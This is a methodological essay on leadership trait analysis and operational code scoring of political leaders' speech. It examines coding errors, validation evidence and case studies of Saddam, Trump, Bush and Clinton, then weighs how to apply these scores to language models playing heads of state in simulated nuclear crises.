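| Self-confidence | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Task focus | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Judged by the mean scores, this leader is reactive under Hermann's rules, but the mean for belief in control is 0.437, only 0.003 below the cut-off. Judged by the second speech alone, the same leader would be evangelistic, which is the opposite on all three dimensions, even though each score in that speech is within 0.05 of its mean. The program can resample a text many times to estimate how uncertain each score is, and an analyst should check those estimates before labelling a leader.

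Researchers also disagree about which traits identify leaders who challenge constraints. According to Kaarbo, Jonathan Keller uses need for power, task focus, distrust and in-group bias, but leaves out belief in control. A trusting leader with a strong belief in control could therefore be classed as challenging constraints in Hermann's scheme and respecting them in Keller's. Keller treats the two classes as ideal types, with most real leaders somewhere in between.

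### How Profiler Plus codes a text

In Hermann's early work, people read and coded texts by hand. Profiler Plus, the program that also applies the operational code scheme, now does most of this coding. It searches each sentence for words and phrases that might be markers. When it finds one, it checks its rules for that marker, which may require certain other words before or after it. If a rule fits, the program records a code. It then adds up the codes, and a formula turns the totals into scores.

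A program can score some traits by matching words such as "absolutely" against a list, but for others it has to interpret the sentence. To score need for power, it has to work out which verb belongs to which subject. To score distrust, it has to recognise that "the regime" and "our neighbours to the north" refer to outsiders. It also has to handle negation and words the leader is quoting from someone else.

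The rules inside *leadeR* are easy to inspect and show where such programs go wrong, though Profiler Plus has its own rules and may make different mistakes. When *leadeR* finds a complexity marker, it searches the preceding 40 characters for a negation. In "I do not believe, whatever our critics in the press may say, that this is absolutely certain", the "not" is too far from "absolutely" to be detected, so an expression of doubt could count as certainty. In "They did not listen, and now war is certainly closer", the "not" is close enough but belongs to a different verb, so the program could wrongly treat "certainly" as negated.

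Ambiguous words also cause errors. "Position" is a task word when a leader sets out a negotiating position, but not in "we are in no position to judge". A rule-based program also misses sarcasm unless someone has written a rule for it.

The automated schemes were also limited to English for about twenty years, so analysts scored many leaders from translated text, and a translator's choice between "perhaps" and "certainly" could affect the result. Five reports in a *Forum* in *International Studies Review* present free schemes for Turkish, Arabic, Spanish, German and Persian, each covering one of the two methods.

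### Testing the complexity scheme

Researchers used the automated LTA scheme for about two decades before anyone published a test of its validity. In *Faith Renewed* (2024), Cassidy LoSasso and Michael Young tested the part that scores conceptual complexity. Young developed Profiler Plus and directs the University at Albany's Leadership Analysis and Influence Operations Laboratory, which describes the project as a validation against "gold standard human coding". They produced a revised scheme, CC_2023, that was roughly twice as accurate as the old one. If accuracy means the share of codings that were correct, the old scheme was right at most about half the time.

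LoSasso and Young also compared the two schemes' scores for 44,173 documents and found a correlation of 0.7305 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7261 to 0.7348). They conclude that earlier findings are likely to hold under the new scheme.

That correlation compares two automated schemes, not an automated scheme with human coders. Squaring it gives 0.53, so the two sets of scores share only about half of their variation. Broad patterns across many leaders may well hold despite that much disagreement. The profile of one leader near a cut-off is less reliable, especially since complexity helps decide whether Hermann's scheme classes someone as open or closed. The revised scheme also has more statistical power, so some older studies may have missed real effects of complexity because their measure was too noisy.

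The test covered one of the seven traits. Young's laboratory says it may be one of several such projects, and that journal editors now ask for more evidence of validity.

### PsyCL as a human baseline

Schafer and Lambert's (2022) *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* dataset is the most convenient human baseline for an AI leader's scores. It covers over 54 million words, scored on both LTA and operational code analysis. Its *Leaders* page gives results for 130 people from 34 countries, with ready-made norm groups for the United States, the United Kingdom and the full sample.

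The basic data are counts for each speech, such as the number of high-complexity and low-complexity words. Users add up the counts for a leader, a year or another unit before calculating the scores. This avoids the averaging problem that probably inflated Putin's risk score. PsyCL's *FAQ* warns that scores based on fewer than 4,000 words are unreliable. Payne's models wrote roughly 1,200 words per side per turn, so a single turn would be too short, but an average game would give each side about 18,600 words.

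Halistoprak, Özdamar and Young used PsyCL to measure how many standard deviations Donald Trump's scores lie from those of other American presidents. An analyst could compare an AI leader with human leaders in the same way after coding its text with the version of Profiler Plus used for PsyCL. PsyCL came out before CC_2023, the newer scheme for coding complexity, so if the analyst compared a model's CC_2023 score with PsyCL's original scores, some of the difference would come from the software.

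Kesgin and McCormick point out that PsyCL's sample is heavily male and Western, and they list only six women. The sample also mixes prepared speeches with spontaneous answers, so it follows neither Hermann's preference nor the usual operational code practice. The Albany laboratory has a larger collection, with scores for more than 700 leaders. It is also working with Xiamen University on Digital Presidents, a project in which language models use retrieved documents to imitate real presidents. The researchers plan to judge the imitations partly by their LTA and operational code scores.

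### What separates the two methods

LTA and operational code analysis can draw different information from the same sentence. In operational code analysis, "We threatened them with sanctions" scores −2 and makes the leader's strategy look less cooperative. In LTA, the threat raises the leader's score for need for power, and the score for belief in control rises because the speaker's side took the initiative. If the leader instead says "We will certainly threaten them with sanctions", the operational code value is the same, but "certainly" lowers the LTA score for complexity.

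Operational code scores describe a leader's beliefs about how their own side and others act, while most LTA scores describe the leader's disposition and way of making decisions, whatever the policy. For example, two leaders who both favour sanctions could have similar strategy scores even if one asks for opposing advice and the other no longer listens to it.

LTA and the operational code both measure how much control leaders believe they have over events. The operational code's P-4 score counts every verb whose subject is the speaker's side, while LTA's score for belief in one's ability to control events counts only the verbs that show that side planning or starting something. A president who keeps repeating "we suffered losses" and "we received no warning" could therefore score high on P-4 and very low on the LTA measure.

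## How well such profiles reveal the beliefs of human leaders

To get from a leader's speeches to a forecast of what the leader will do, an analyst has to make four assumptions:

1. The words are the leader's own.
2. They express what the leader believes, and not just what suits the audience.
3. The belief lasts.
4. The belief affects what the leader does.

Researchers have tested all four on real politicians. Public speech seems to be a fair guide to a leader's general outlook but a much worse guide to their views on a particular rival. The link from beliefs to behaviour has the least evidence.

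### Whose words they are

Hermann prefers interviews partly because speechwriters draft so many speeches, but Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young (2023), in *Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy?*, point out that leaders rehearse most interviews and that their staff may write the answers in advance. Özdamar and his co-authors also had trouble finding enough long interview answers from presidential candidates, so they ran both methods on a set of Donald Trump's campaign texts that included only two interviews.

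Walker and colleagues treat a president's profile as the operational code of the whole administration, without trying to separate the president's own ideas from those of advisers. This is reasonable for forecasting, since the administration carries out the policy. But a profile of an administration can't support claims about one person's psychology, such as the theory that Putin's control score comes from his time in Dresden.

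Comparing a leader's public speeches with the same person's unscripted talk would be a better test. Saddam Hussein left a large amount of both.

### Public and private speech

After invading Iraq in 2003, US forces found thousands of recordings of Saddam's private meetings and telephone calls. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him, and he did not expect outsiders to hear it. Two political scientists used Profiler Plus to analyze 58,000 words of the transcripts and 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They compared two scores from each method with the averages for 110 world leaders. The standard deviation in the last column measures how much those leaders' scores varied.

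| Score | Private | Public | Average leader (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-1, all topics | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.34 (0.19) |
| I-1, all topics | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 (0.15) |
| Belief in control, all topics | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 (0.04) |
| Complexity, all topics | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 (0.04) |
| P-1, on the United States | 0.19 | −0.06 | |
| I-1, on the United States | −0.14 | 0.37 | |

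Across all topics, Saddam was about as hostile in private as in public. The researchers also scored what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel separately, which gave 16 comparisons between private and public speech. In 13 of them, both scores fell on the same side of the average leader's. They report that 13 pairs were also within one standard deviation of each other, though their published scores give 12. They conclude that analysts can infer private beliefs from public speech.

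That conclusion holds for Saddam's general outlook, but not for his approach to the United States. He described Iraq's side of that relationship as mostly cooperative in public and mostly hostile in private. The gap is 3.4 standard deviations, on the score an American analyst would most have wanted to get right. The researchers say the differences on the United States, except in complexity, are of degree rather than kind, but that is hard to accept when this score changes sign. He also made the United States sound more hostile in public than in private, and both differences are what one would expect from propaganda.

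Saddam may have been performing for his ministers as well. The researchers concede this and say it might take a diary to reveal his more private views. Still, he made policy in those meetings, so what he said there matters even if some of it was for show.

Kennedy also taped his deliberations. Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, used VICS to compare Kennedy's public statements with newly available records, and found evidence that he was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis. But Jonathan Renshon's 2009 study of Kennedy supported the view that public statements reveal private beliefs. Both findings could be right if a leader's public statements reveal his general outlook but not his intentions towards a rival in a crisis. That would also fit the scores for Saddam.

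Officials judging a rival as events unfolded seem to have relied more on actions than on words. Katagiri and Min analysed over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 and found that material actions shaped White House perceptions more than either public or private diplomatic communication. However, these communications were messages that governments chose to send, and profilers look for what leaders reveal unintentionally.

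### Taking populists literally

Software can also misread a sincere speaker. Luengas (2020), in *The VICS Test*, argues that this happens systematically with populists, because they use short, simple statements that depend on context for their meaning. Since automated VICS codes each verb at face value, it should make them look more cooperative than they are.

Luengas gives some convincing examples of the software misreading what leaders say. At a rally in 2016, Trump complained that America's allies were taking advantage of it. The software coded each "We protect South Korea" as a reward from self and "They pay us peanuts" as a reward from others, both worth +3. In a speech for the campaign to leave the European Union, Boris Johnson said that calling the EU a matter of economics was like saying the Italian Mafia is interested in olive oil. The software coded both halves of the comparison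 as friendly statements about others. For that 151-word passage, Johnson's I-1 was the maximum, 1.0, and his P-1 was 0.45.

To test the argument, Luengas scored 41 speeches (189,309 words in total) by Trump, Johnson and India's prime minister Narendra Modi, and compared the scores with those of a norm group of 168 politicians. Luengas reasons that nationalists should be less cooperative than the average leader, so average scores would suggest that the software is biased.

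| | Johnson | Trump | Modi | Norm group (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 (0.28) |
| I-1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.35 (0.34) |

None of these scores is significantly below the average, which Luengas takes as support for the hypothesis. But the hypothesis could hardly have failed this test. Luengas counts a leader as different only if the score is at least two standard deviations from the average, so a populist would have needed an I-1 below about −0.33, which means describing one's own side as hostile twice as often as cooperative. Even Saddam's private I-1 of 0.26 would not count as different.

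The assumption about nationalists is doubtful too. Fouquet and Brummer say in *Distrustful in Domestic Politics, Self-Confident in Foreign Policy* (2025) that populist leaders often have confrontational records at home but relatively cooperative ones abroad. If so, average scores on foreign policy may be correct.

Luengas describes the evidence as suggestive, not definitive. The examples prove that the software makes such mistakes, but not that it makes them more often with populists. If it misreads everyone's irony and complaints equally often, the errors also raise the norm group's scores and largely cancel out. Settling this would require coding speeches by populists and other politicians by hand and comparing the software's error rates for the two groups.

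The choice of norm group had a larger effect on the verdict about Trump. Luengas gave him an I-1 of 0.30 as a candidate, and so did Özdamar and colleagues. That score is only slightly below the average for Luengas's 168 politicians, which makes him a typical politician. But he looks extraordinarily hostile when compared with American presidents, the group that Özdamar and colleagues used, because the score is 2.9 standard deviations below their average.

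### How long a profile lasts

Walker and colleagues looked for changes over time in 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton, and found few. Both presidents came to see other actors as more predictable, and Bush's P-1 was lower in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, than in his other years (p = 0.03). Walker and colleagues concluded that the two men's beliefs were stable, but with so few speeches, the tests could have missed all but large changes.

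A new job may change a leader's scores. Luengas cites three studies as evidence: Renshon's 2008 work on George W. Bush, Huiyun Feng's 2009 article on China, and Esra Çuhadar and colleagues' 2017 comparison of Turkish leaders in different offices. Luengas also split the three populists' speeches into those from before and after each took power.

| | P-1 before | P-1 after | I-1 before | I-1 after |
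| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Trump | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Modi | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Luengas predicted that Johnson would become more cooperative because he needed a deal with the EU, that Trump would hardly change, and that Modi would become more cooperative because he wanted more trade. The first two predictions came true. Modi's view of others became friendlier, but his own strategy became slightly less cooperative. None of the changes in the table is larger than 0.7 of the norm group's standard deviation, so these leaders' scores changed fairly little.

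A leader's scores can depend much more on topic than on time or office. When Özdamar and colleagues scored only the parts of Trump's campaign speeches about the jihadist group Islamic State, his P-1 fell from 0.14 to −0.01 and his complexity score from 0.60 to 0.48. His complexity went from average for an American president to 3.4 standard deviations below average. These passages came from the same speeches, so he had not changed his mind.

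The effect of topic also differs by trait. In a study of eleven populist heads of government, Fouquet and Brummer found limited variation between domestic and foreign topics in most traits, including need for power and complexity. But the great majority of the leaders were more distrustful when talking about domestic politics and more self-confident when talking about foreign affairs. A single distrust score for all topics would hide this difference, and it would partly depend on how much of the text was about domestic politics and how much about foreign affairs.

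### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Walker and colleagues tested their profiles of Bush and Clinton against what the two administrations did in four conflicts. They collected American words and deeds towards Panama, Iraq, Haiti and the Bosnian Serbs from newspaper reports and scored them from −3 to +3, the scale used for verbs in VICS. They grouped these into 159 moves. A move is everything one side said or did between two actions by its opponent, and its score is the sum of the values. The team expected Bush to be less cooperative and less flexible than Clinton.

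| Average score of US moves | Bush in Panama | Bush in the Gulf | Clinton in Haiti | Clinton in Bosnia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a friendly move | −5.00 | −3.89 | 0.40 | −3.11 |
| After a hostile move | −3.56 | −4.24 | −10.07 | −4.21 |

Overall, neither president was more hostile, so the prediction about cooperation failed. The prediction about flexibility did better, since Clinton responded to what the opponent did while Bush behaved much the same either way. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but small. The published test statistic implies that it explains about 3 per cent of the variation in moves that the other factors leave unexplained. Nearly all of it comes from Haiti, since Clinton's moves in Bosnia did not depend significantly on the opponent's.

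It is also unclear whether the profiles predicted this result. Clinton's moves swung between friendly and hostile. I-4a is supposed to measure that kind of flexibility, but the presidents' scores on it were almost identical (0.22 for Clinton and 0.23 for Bush). They differed significantly on I-4b, which concerns switching between words and deeds. The statistical test used neither score, only which man was president, so any difference between the two administrations would have counted as support for the operational code. The speeches also came from the same years as the conflicts, so this was not a forecast.

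Özdamar and colleagues asked whether Trump's speeches in the 2016 campaign could have predicted his policy in the Middle East. His P-1 score was 3.3 standard deviations below the average for American presidents, and his distrust score was 4.2 above it. They nevertheless saw him as a pragmatist who would avoid commitments that brought no quick return, and they argue that his decision to withdraw troops from Syria fits this profile. They say they reached the same expectation in a first draft in late 2016, which would make it a real forecast. However, they submitted the article in 2022, after Trump's first term, and matched the profile to his policies without a statistical test.

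The scores alone don't lead to that forecast, since a candidate who sees a hostile world and distrusts almost everyone could just as well start wars. Trump's complexity score (0.60) was higher than his self-confidence score (0.43), which is one argument for his pragmatism, but the average president shows an even larger gap (0.59 against 0.35). Hermann's rule, which compares each trait with the norm group, classifies Trump as closed to information.

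The two measures of control are more problematic. On Islamic State, Trump's P-4 score rose from 0.29 to 0.34, which Özdamar and colleagues interpret as a sign that he thought he could make a difference. His LTA score for belief in control fell from 0.42 to 0.35, which they interpret as a sign of reluctance to get involved. Interpreting the scores this freely, they could have explained either a withdrawal or an escalation.

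White, in *Profiling the President*, applied the same two methods to Trump and found low complexity and pronounced in-group bias, whereas Özdamar and colleagues found average complexity and unusually low in-group bias. White places Trump in Hermann's expansionistic style, which Hermann's research links to a greater likelihood of armed conflict, and uses the profile to explain four nationalist policies Trump had already adopted. White's profile suggests a president inclined to fight and the other suggests one inclined to stay out, yet both supposedly explain his foreign policy, which illustrates the main weakness of matching profiles to events afterwards.

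Even a correct profile might not predict what a leader does next. A leader can hold hostile beliefs about a country but leave it alone out of prudence. Events may also shape both beliefs and policy. Walker, Schafer and Lambert (2025), in *Individual Leaders and the State*, treat terrorist attacks as one of the influences on Israeli leaders' beliefs. If an attack leads a prime minister to sound more hostile and order a reprisal, the words and the action will match even if the belief had no effect on the decision. The best reply is that beliefs that stay the same while events change can't simply be reactions to those events. The stability of Bush's and Clinton's scores supports this, though the evidence is limited to 20 speeches.

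### The standard for a model

Three teams have scored Trump as a candidate, each using its own selection of speeches, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how repeatable a profile of a human leader is.

| | Özdamar and colleagues | Walker's team, 2018 | Luengas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| P-4 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| I-1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Özdamar and colleagues' P-1 score for Trump differs by 0.12 from the one Walker's team found. American presidents vary so little on P-1 that this is 1.7 standard deviations. Özdamar and colleagues still consider their differences from Walker's team slight, because both results put Trump in the same type of belief system.

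An AI leader's profile is about as repeatable as Trump's if its P-1 and I-1 scores stay within about 0.1 between samples of its writing. The samples have to cover the same topics, because a change of topic alone can move a human leader's score by several standard deviations. Private and public text should agree within one standard deviation of the norm group in about three-quarters of comparisons, as Saddam's did. An analyst should also check the scores for each rival separately, because Saddam's overall average hid the largest difference between his private and public text.

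Those figures measure consistency, and a consistent score can still be wrong. Human coders agreed with one another about 90 per cent of the time, but the older automated scheme for complexity was far less accurate. A model's complexity score therefore needs checking against human coding before anyone interprets it.

The evidence that such profiles predict how human leaders behave is very weak. It consists of a small effect based on two presidents and a forecast about Trump that depended heavily on interpretation. AI agents are easier to test because, while historians can't rerun the Haiti crisis with Bush in charge, researchers can put different models through the same simulated crisis hundreds of times and record the predictions based on each profile before the first move.

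## Applying the two coding schemes to text written by AI leaders

No published study appears to have applied operational code analysis or LTA to text from language models acting as heads of state. The University at Albany's plan to score imitations of real presidents comes closest. For now, anyone interpreting an AI leader's scores has to rely on the coding rules, the published simulations and research on related questions.

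The closest finished work, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), uses a cruder verb count on four language models' writing about the war in Ukraine. Of the verbs within 80 characters of a mention of Russia, 59 to 64 per cent were offensive ones such as "capture", and Russia got 2.3 to 3.7 times as many offensive verbs as Ukraine. But counting by distance can't show who did what. In "Ukraine repelled the Russians who attacked Kharkiv", both verbs are close to both countries. VICS avoids this problem by tying each verb to its subject.

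The same paper found that a model's wording can differ from what it expects. One model used success words about Russia 14 times as often as failure words, even though it knew that most of the captures in question had not happened. Treating its wording as a forecast would therefore have produced a wrong forecast.

A study of AI leaders could start immediately, because Payne has put the tournament's code and results online. Each turn has 90 data fields, with public statements stored separately from private rationales. This material is better in several ways than what profilers of human leaders get. It is plentiful, and different models face the same crisis with the same briefing. Researchers got Saddam Hussein's private conversations only because Iraq was invaded, but Payne's software saves private text every turn. AI leaders also have no speechwriters, although whoever writes the prompt can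 have a similar influence.

### Words that come from the prompt

Payne's brief for Premier Beta describes the leader as "unpredictable", "pragmatic" and "ultimately calculating", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Playing Beta, Gemini wrote on the first turn of one game that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" while making decisions through "a calculating assessment" of its biases and the state's "pragmatic needs". Payne treats this as self-awareness and compares it to Richard Nixon's "madman theory". But Gemini had no past behaviour to reflect on at turn 1, and the passage reuses four of the brief's descriptions.

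Claude borrowed from the prompt in a similar way when it dismissed GPT-5.2's "young, inexperienced leadership", which is how Beta's intelligence briefing describes Alpha's.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) gives a rough idea of how common this is. In texts that models wrote to display particular personality traits, 16 per cent of the linguistic patterns came from the prompts. The figure would vary with the length and style of the prompt, so it doesn't apply directly to Payne's games.

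Copied adjectives such as "unpredictable" have little effect on VICS scores because VICS codes verbs, so copied accounts of what the rival is doing matter much more. In Payne's Regime Survival scenario, the briefing describes an opponent who is working to overthrow the government, infiltrating its security services and preparing a coup. A model that merely summarises this briefing will attribute many hostile verbs to others, which will lower its P-1 score whatever it "believes" about politics.

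Payne answers the charge of priming by arguing that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefs, and that each kept its own style on both sides. That is a good reason to think the briefs don't explain the differences between models. But a hostile brief could still lower every model's P-1 by the same amount, so comparisons between models with identical prompts are safer than claims based on absolute scores, such as "Claude has a hostile view of the world".

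The simplest remedy for copying from the prompt is masking. Before scoring, the analyst removes any run of, say, four or more words that also appears in the prompt, along with the trait words from the brief. The analyst should also score the prompt by itself to see which way copying would shift the scores. Masking can't catch paraphrases and may delete a view the model would have expressed anyway, so it is best to report the scores both with and without it.

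The list of available actions causes a similar problem. Gemini justified one move by saying that anything less than a direct "Nuclear Threat" against the rival's forces would show that brinkmanship worked. "Nuclear Threat" is an option on Payne's menu, described there as targeting the opponent's forces and demanding withdrawal. If a model copies such a description into its rationale, verbs that Payne chose raise the model's LTA score for need for power.

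The menu also limits which actions a model can talk about taking. Payne's 30 options offer no way to reward the rival except by retreating or showing restraint, and no model picked any of the eight concessions. A low share of rewards on I-5 would therefore be unsurprising, and it could not be compared with Bill Clinton's 43 per cent because Clinton could send aid.

People also pick up the vocabulary of an exercise. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) lists the ten most common words in the actions of human players and of each of several models in geopolitical simulations. For political actions, nine of the humans' ten words are also in ChatGPT's top ten, including "summit", "phone" and "organize". This overlap suggests that much of the wording came from the exercise materials. Replacing each option's name and description with a neutral marker before scoring would remove the most obvious copying.

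### Who counts as "I"

LTA's self-confidence score depends on how a speaker uses "I" and "my", and Payne's reflection step makes the model write about its own abilities. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote sentences such as "I can calibrate uncertainty", then admitted that its predictions had not improved. A coder might count the "I" in the claim as speaking with authority but not the "I" in the admission. Both pronouns are there because Payne's form requires a self-assessment, which human leaders rarely have to write during a crisis.

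Public statements can have the opposite problem. In one, GPT-5.2, playing State Alpha, announced that "State Alpha will not accept a coerced territorial outcome". The refusal should be coded as self because State Alpha is the speaker. A program without this information will code it as other, and a hostile act by the speaker will lower P-1 instead of I-1.

The same order can therefore be coded in three ways, depending on its subject. "I will blockade the strait" counts as self in VICS, and its pronoun counts toward the LTA self-confidence score. "We will blockade the strait" also counts as self but does not affect the self-confidence score. "State Alpha will blockade the strait" may count as an act by someone else.

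For VICS, the analyst can fix this by replacing every name for the model's own side with one marker. Self-confidence scores are harder to correct. The analyst should leave out the self-assessment fields and compare scores only between texts written under the same instructions. The resulting scores are still not comparable with Hermann's average of 0.62, which came from people answering other people's questions.

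### House style

Models have verbal habits that show up whatever role they play. Savoy (2024), in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o write State of the Union addresses for six presidents, from Reagan to Biden. Although the prompts included the real address for that year, GPT-4o used "we", "us" and "our" about twice as often as the presidents (8.3 per cent of words against 4.2) and used "I" and "me" much less.

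Savoy notes that in psychological research, frequent "we" and infrequent "I" are signs of high status. On a measure that combines such pronouns, GPT-4o scores 8.08, while the highest-scoring president, Trump, scores 3.81. But Savoy pooled the speeches that GPT-4o wrote for all six presidents, so the result describes GPT-4o's prose rather than any single character it played. Newer models will also have writing habits, though these may differ from GPT-4o's.

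The effect on an operational code could be large. Dyson and Parent's mainstream leaders have an average P-4 of 0.26, or 26 self verbs in every 100. If more frequent use of "we" doubled the self verbs and changed nothing else, P-4 would rise to 52/126 = 0.41. That is well above the 0.34 that Dyson and Parent took as a sign of Putin's preoccupation with control.

The verbs a model uses most also affect its scores. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) compares French and Italian politicians' speeches with GPT's versions. The GPT texts relied heavily on verbs of change, and the paper examines common ones such as "protect", "build" and "reinforce". VICS software tends to code such verbs as friendly, as it did with Trump's "We protect South Korea". A model that uses them often will get a cooperative I-1 score in almost any role.

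Style can change the personality that software infers from the same underlying text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compares people's writing with language models' versions of it. The models' versions made the writers seem about half a standard deviation less extraverted and slightly more agreeable, but lower in empathetic concern.

An analyst can estimate a model's house style by having it describe the same crisis as a historian rather than a leader. The difference between the two sets of scores shows what the leader role adds. Subtracting this baseline also removes verbal habits, which would normally count as part of a human leader's profile if they were lifelong. But if a model also writes about protecting and reinforcing things in a hotel review, the habit is poor evidence of how it would run a country.

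### Compared with whom, and how many

Existing norm groups come mostly from politicians' public speech on many subjects, usually in peacetime. Payne's models wrote only about a nuclear confrontation. Trump's complexity score fell by several standard deviations when researchers scored only his passages on Islamic State, so almost any AI leader would look abnormal compared with these norm groups.

Transcripts of human crisis meetings would be a closer match. Payne notes that the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis come to about 260,000 words, roughly what each model in the tournament wrote. But the transcripts record conversations among many people, while each model wrote alone, following a fixed template. The best comparison would be text by people who played the same game and explained their reasons in the same template.

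Expert judgement is another possible benchmark. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, NATO defence attachés played a five-turn Arctic crisis against an AI adversary. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then assessed whether the AI's behaviour fitted recognisable patterns of Russian practice. This tests how well a model imitates a particular country, but it can't provide an average for judging whether a P-1 score is high or low.

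A norm group of models is easier to build, but its size is easy to overestimate. Payne's 329 turns produced about 650 sets of rationales, all from three models playing two characters. More samples from Claude improve the estimate of how Claude writes in this game but add very little information about how language models in general write.

Statisticians correct for the similarity between texts from the same model by dividing the number of texts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of texts per model and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between models. If three models write 200 texts each and *ρ* is 0.3, the 600 texts count as 600 / (1 + 199 × 0.3), or about ten, independent texts. A norm group therefore needs many models from different developers, with one average score per model. Successive versions of the same model shouldn't count as unrelated leaders.

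### What a passive sentence hides

Grammar can change a score even when the prompt, the role and the opinion stay the same. Suppose an AI leader writes:

> State Beta has threatened our ally and attacked our outposts. We will support our ally and warn Beta.

The verbs about Beta score −2 and −3. Both are hostile, so P-1 is −1, and their average gives a P-2 of −2.5/3 = −0.83. The leader's own verbs are "support" (+1) and "warn", which counts as a threat (−2). One is positive and one is negative, so I-1 is 0, and their average gives an I-2 of −0.5/3 = −0.17. Two of the four verbs are the leader's own, so P-4 is 0.5.

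Suppose the first sentence instead reads "Our ally has been threatened and our outposts have been attacked." The leader's view of the situation hasn't changed, and the reader still knows who is responsible. But the sentence no longer names who made the threat or carried out the attacks, so a coder who needs an actor has nothing to record.

| Score | Active sentence | Passive, no actor recorded | Passive, grammatical subject treated as actor |
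| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-1 | −1.00 | No score | −1.00 |
| P-2 | −0.83 | No score | −0.67 |
| I-1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| I-2 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.44 |
| P-4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

P-1 and P-2 disappear, and P-4 doubles to its maximum, so a leader who has just described being attacked appears to feel in complete control. The last column shows what would happen if a badly written program treated "our outposts" as the attacker and recorded an attack by the leader's own side.

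Nouns can obscure who is acting in the same way. In one of Payne's games, Claude warned that any launch of nuclear weapons against its territory "will trigger immediate and overwhelming response". The subject of "trigger" is the launch, and the noun "response" doesn't specify who would respond. A strict coder would therefore not record a threat by self, even though the sentence threatens nuclear retaliation.

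Human leaders also use sentences that leave out the actor, and over a long text some of the resulting errors may cancel out. But they won't cancel out in a comparison between two models if one writes in a more bureaucratic style. An analyst should therefore check how often each model leaves out the actor, and have a coder restore it where the context makes it clear.

### Language models as coders

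A language model can use the surrounding text to work out who attacked the outposts. It can also handle phrases that simple rules misclassify. In the Regime Survival briefing, for example, the enemy has been "supporting internal opposition groups". A program that takes "supporting" literally will count this as friendly, while a language model can classify it as subversion.

Recent evidence on using models to code political text is encouraging. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues used models to place party manifestos on six policy scales. The results typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys, and a repeat three months later correlated above 0.95 with the first run. But scoring a whole manifesto on immigration is a different task from classifying every verb in it, and errors on single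 sentences can average out over a long document.

Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, looked for signs of traits closer to those in LTA in single sentences from German politicians' statements. The traits were agency (assertiveness and the will to take control) and communion (empathy and compassion). The best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached an F1 score of 0.77, and a simpler word-based classifier reached 0.63 at best. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Agreement among the human coders, measured on a different scale that corrects for chance, was between 0.70 and 0.78, so they found some of these sentences difficult too.

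Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make the most direct comparison of models with people in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance. Every model except the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with the humans. Models and humans also tended to disagree about the same texts.

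This was a fairly low standard, however, because the human coders were the three authors, who deliberately did not train together or discuss hard cases. Walker's team trained its coders first. Matching untrained coders doesn't show that a model could match trained ones on VICS.

Clear written instructions made a large difference. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a task on an adversary's domestic politics, adding sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved. Two small, older models got worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

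A codebook is especially important for VICS because VICS labels are ordinary words with special meanings. For example, "Reward" covers friendly deeds in general, including freeing prisoners. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether models follow such definitions or just guess from the label. They gave each label another category's definition, and also tried replacing the labels with meaningless names. Both models they tested this way did worse. The researchers also added a rule that a category did not apply if the text mentioned an elephant, then added mentions of elephants to the texts. The models often failed to apply the rule.

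Those were small models from 2024, and current ones follow instructions much better. The tests are still easy to repeat with the six VICS categories. If a model codes "We freed their prisoners" as a reward but fails to code it as "Category 6" when that name replaces "reward" and the definition stays the same, it isn't using the codebook.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tests models on a task very close to VICS coding. The models had to identify who acted on whom, decide whether the action was verbal or material and cooperative or hostile, and choose one of 15 labels such as "threaten" and "aid". Four small models, given the relevant parts of the codebook for each sentence, had F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.67. On a separate task with only two categories, they scored between 0.77 and 0.85. The datasets differ, but the gap suggests that P-1 and I-1, which need only a friendly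 or hostile code, would be more reliable than the six-way breakdown in I-5.

### When models grade their own kind

A further risk of using a model to code another model's text is that the coder may favour writing that resembles its own. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 rationales from models playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They had one model from Google and one from Anthropic code about a tenth of the rationales. Models from both companies had also written some of the rationales.

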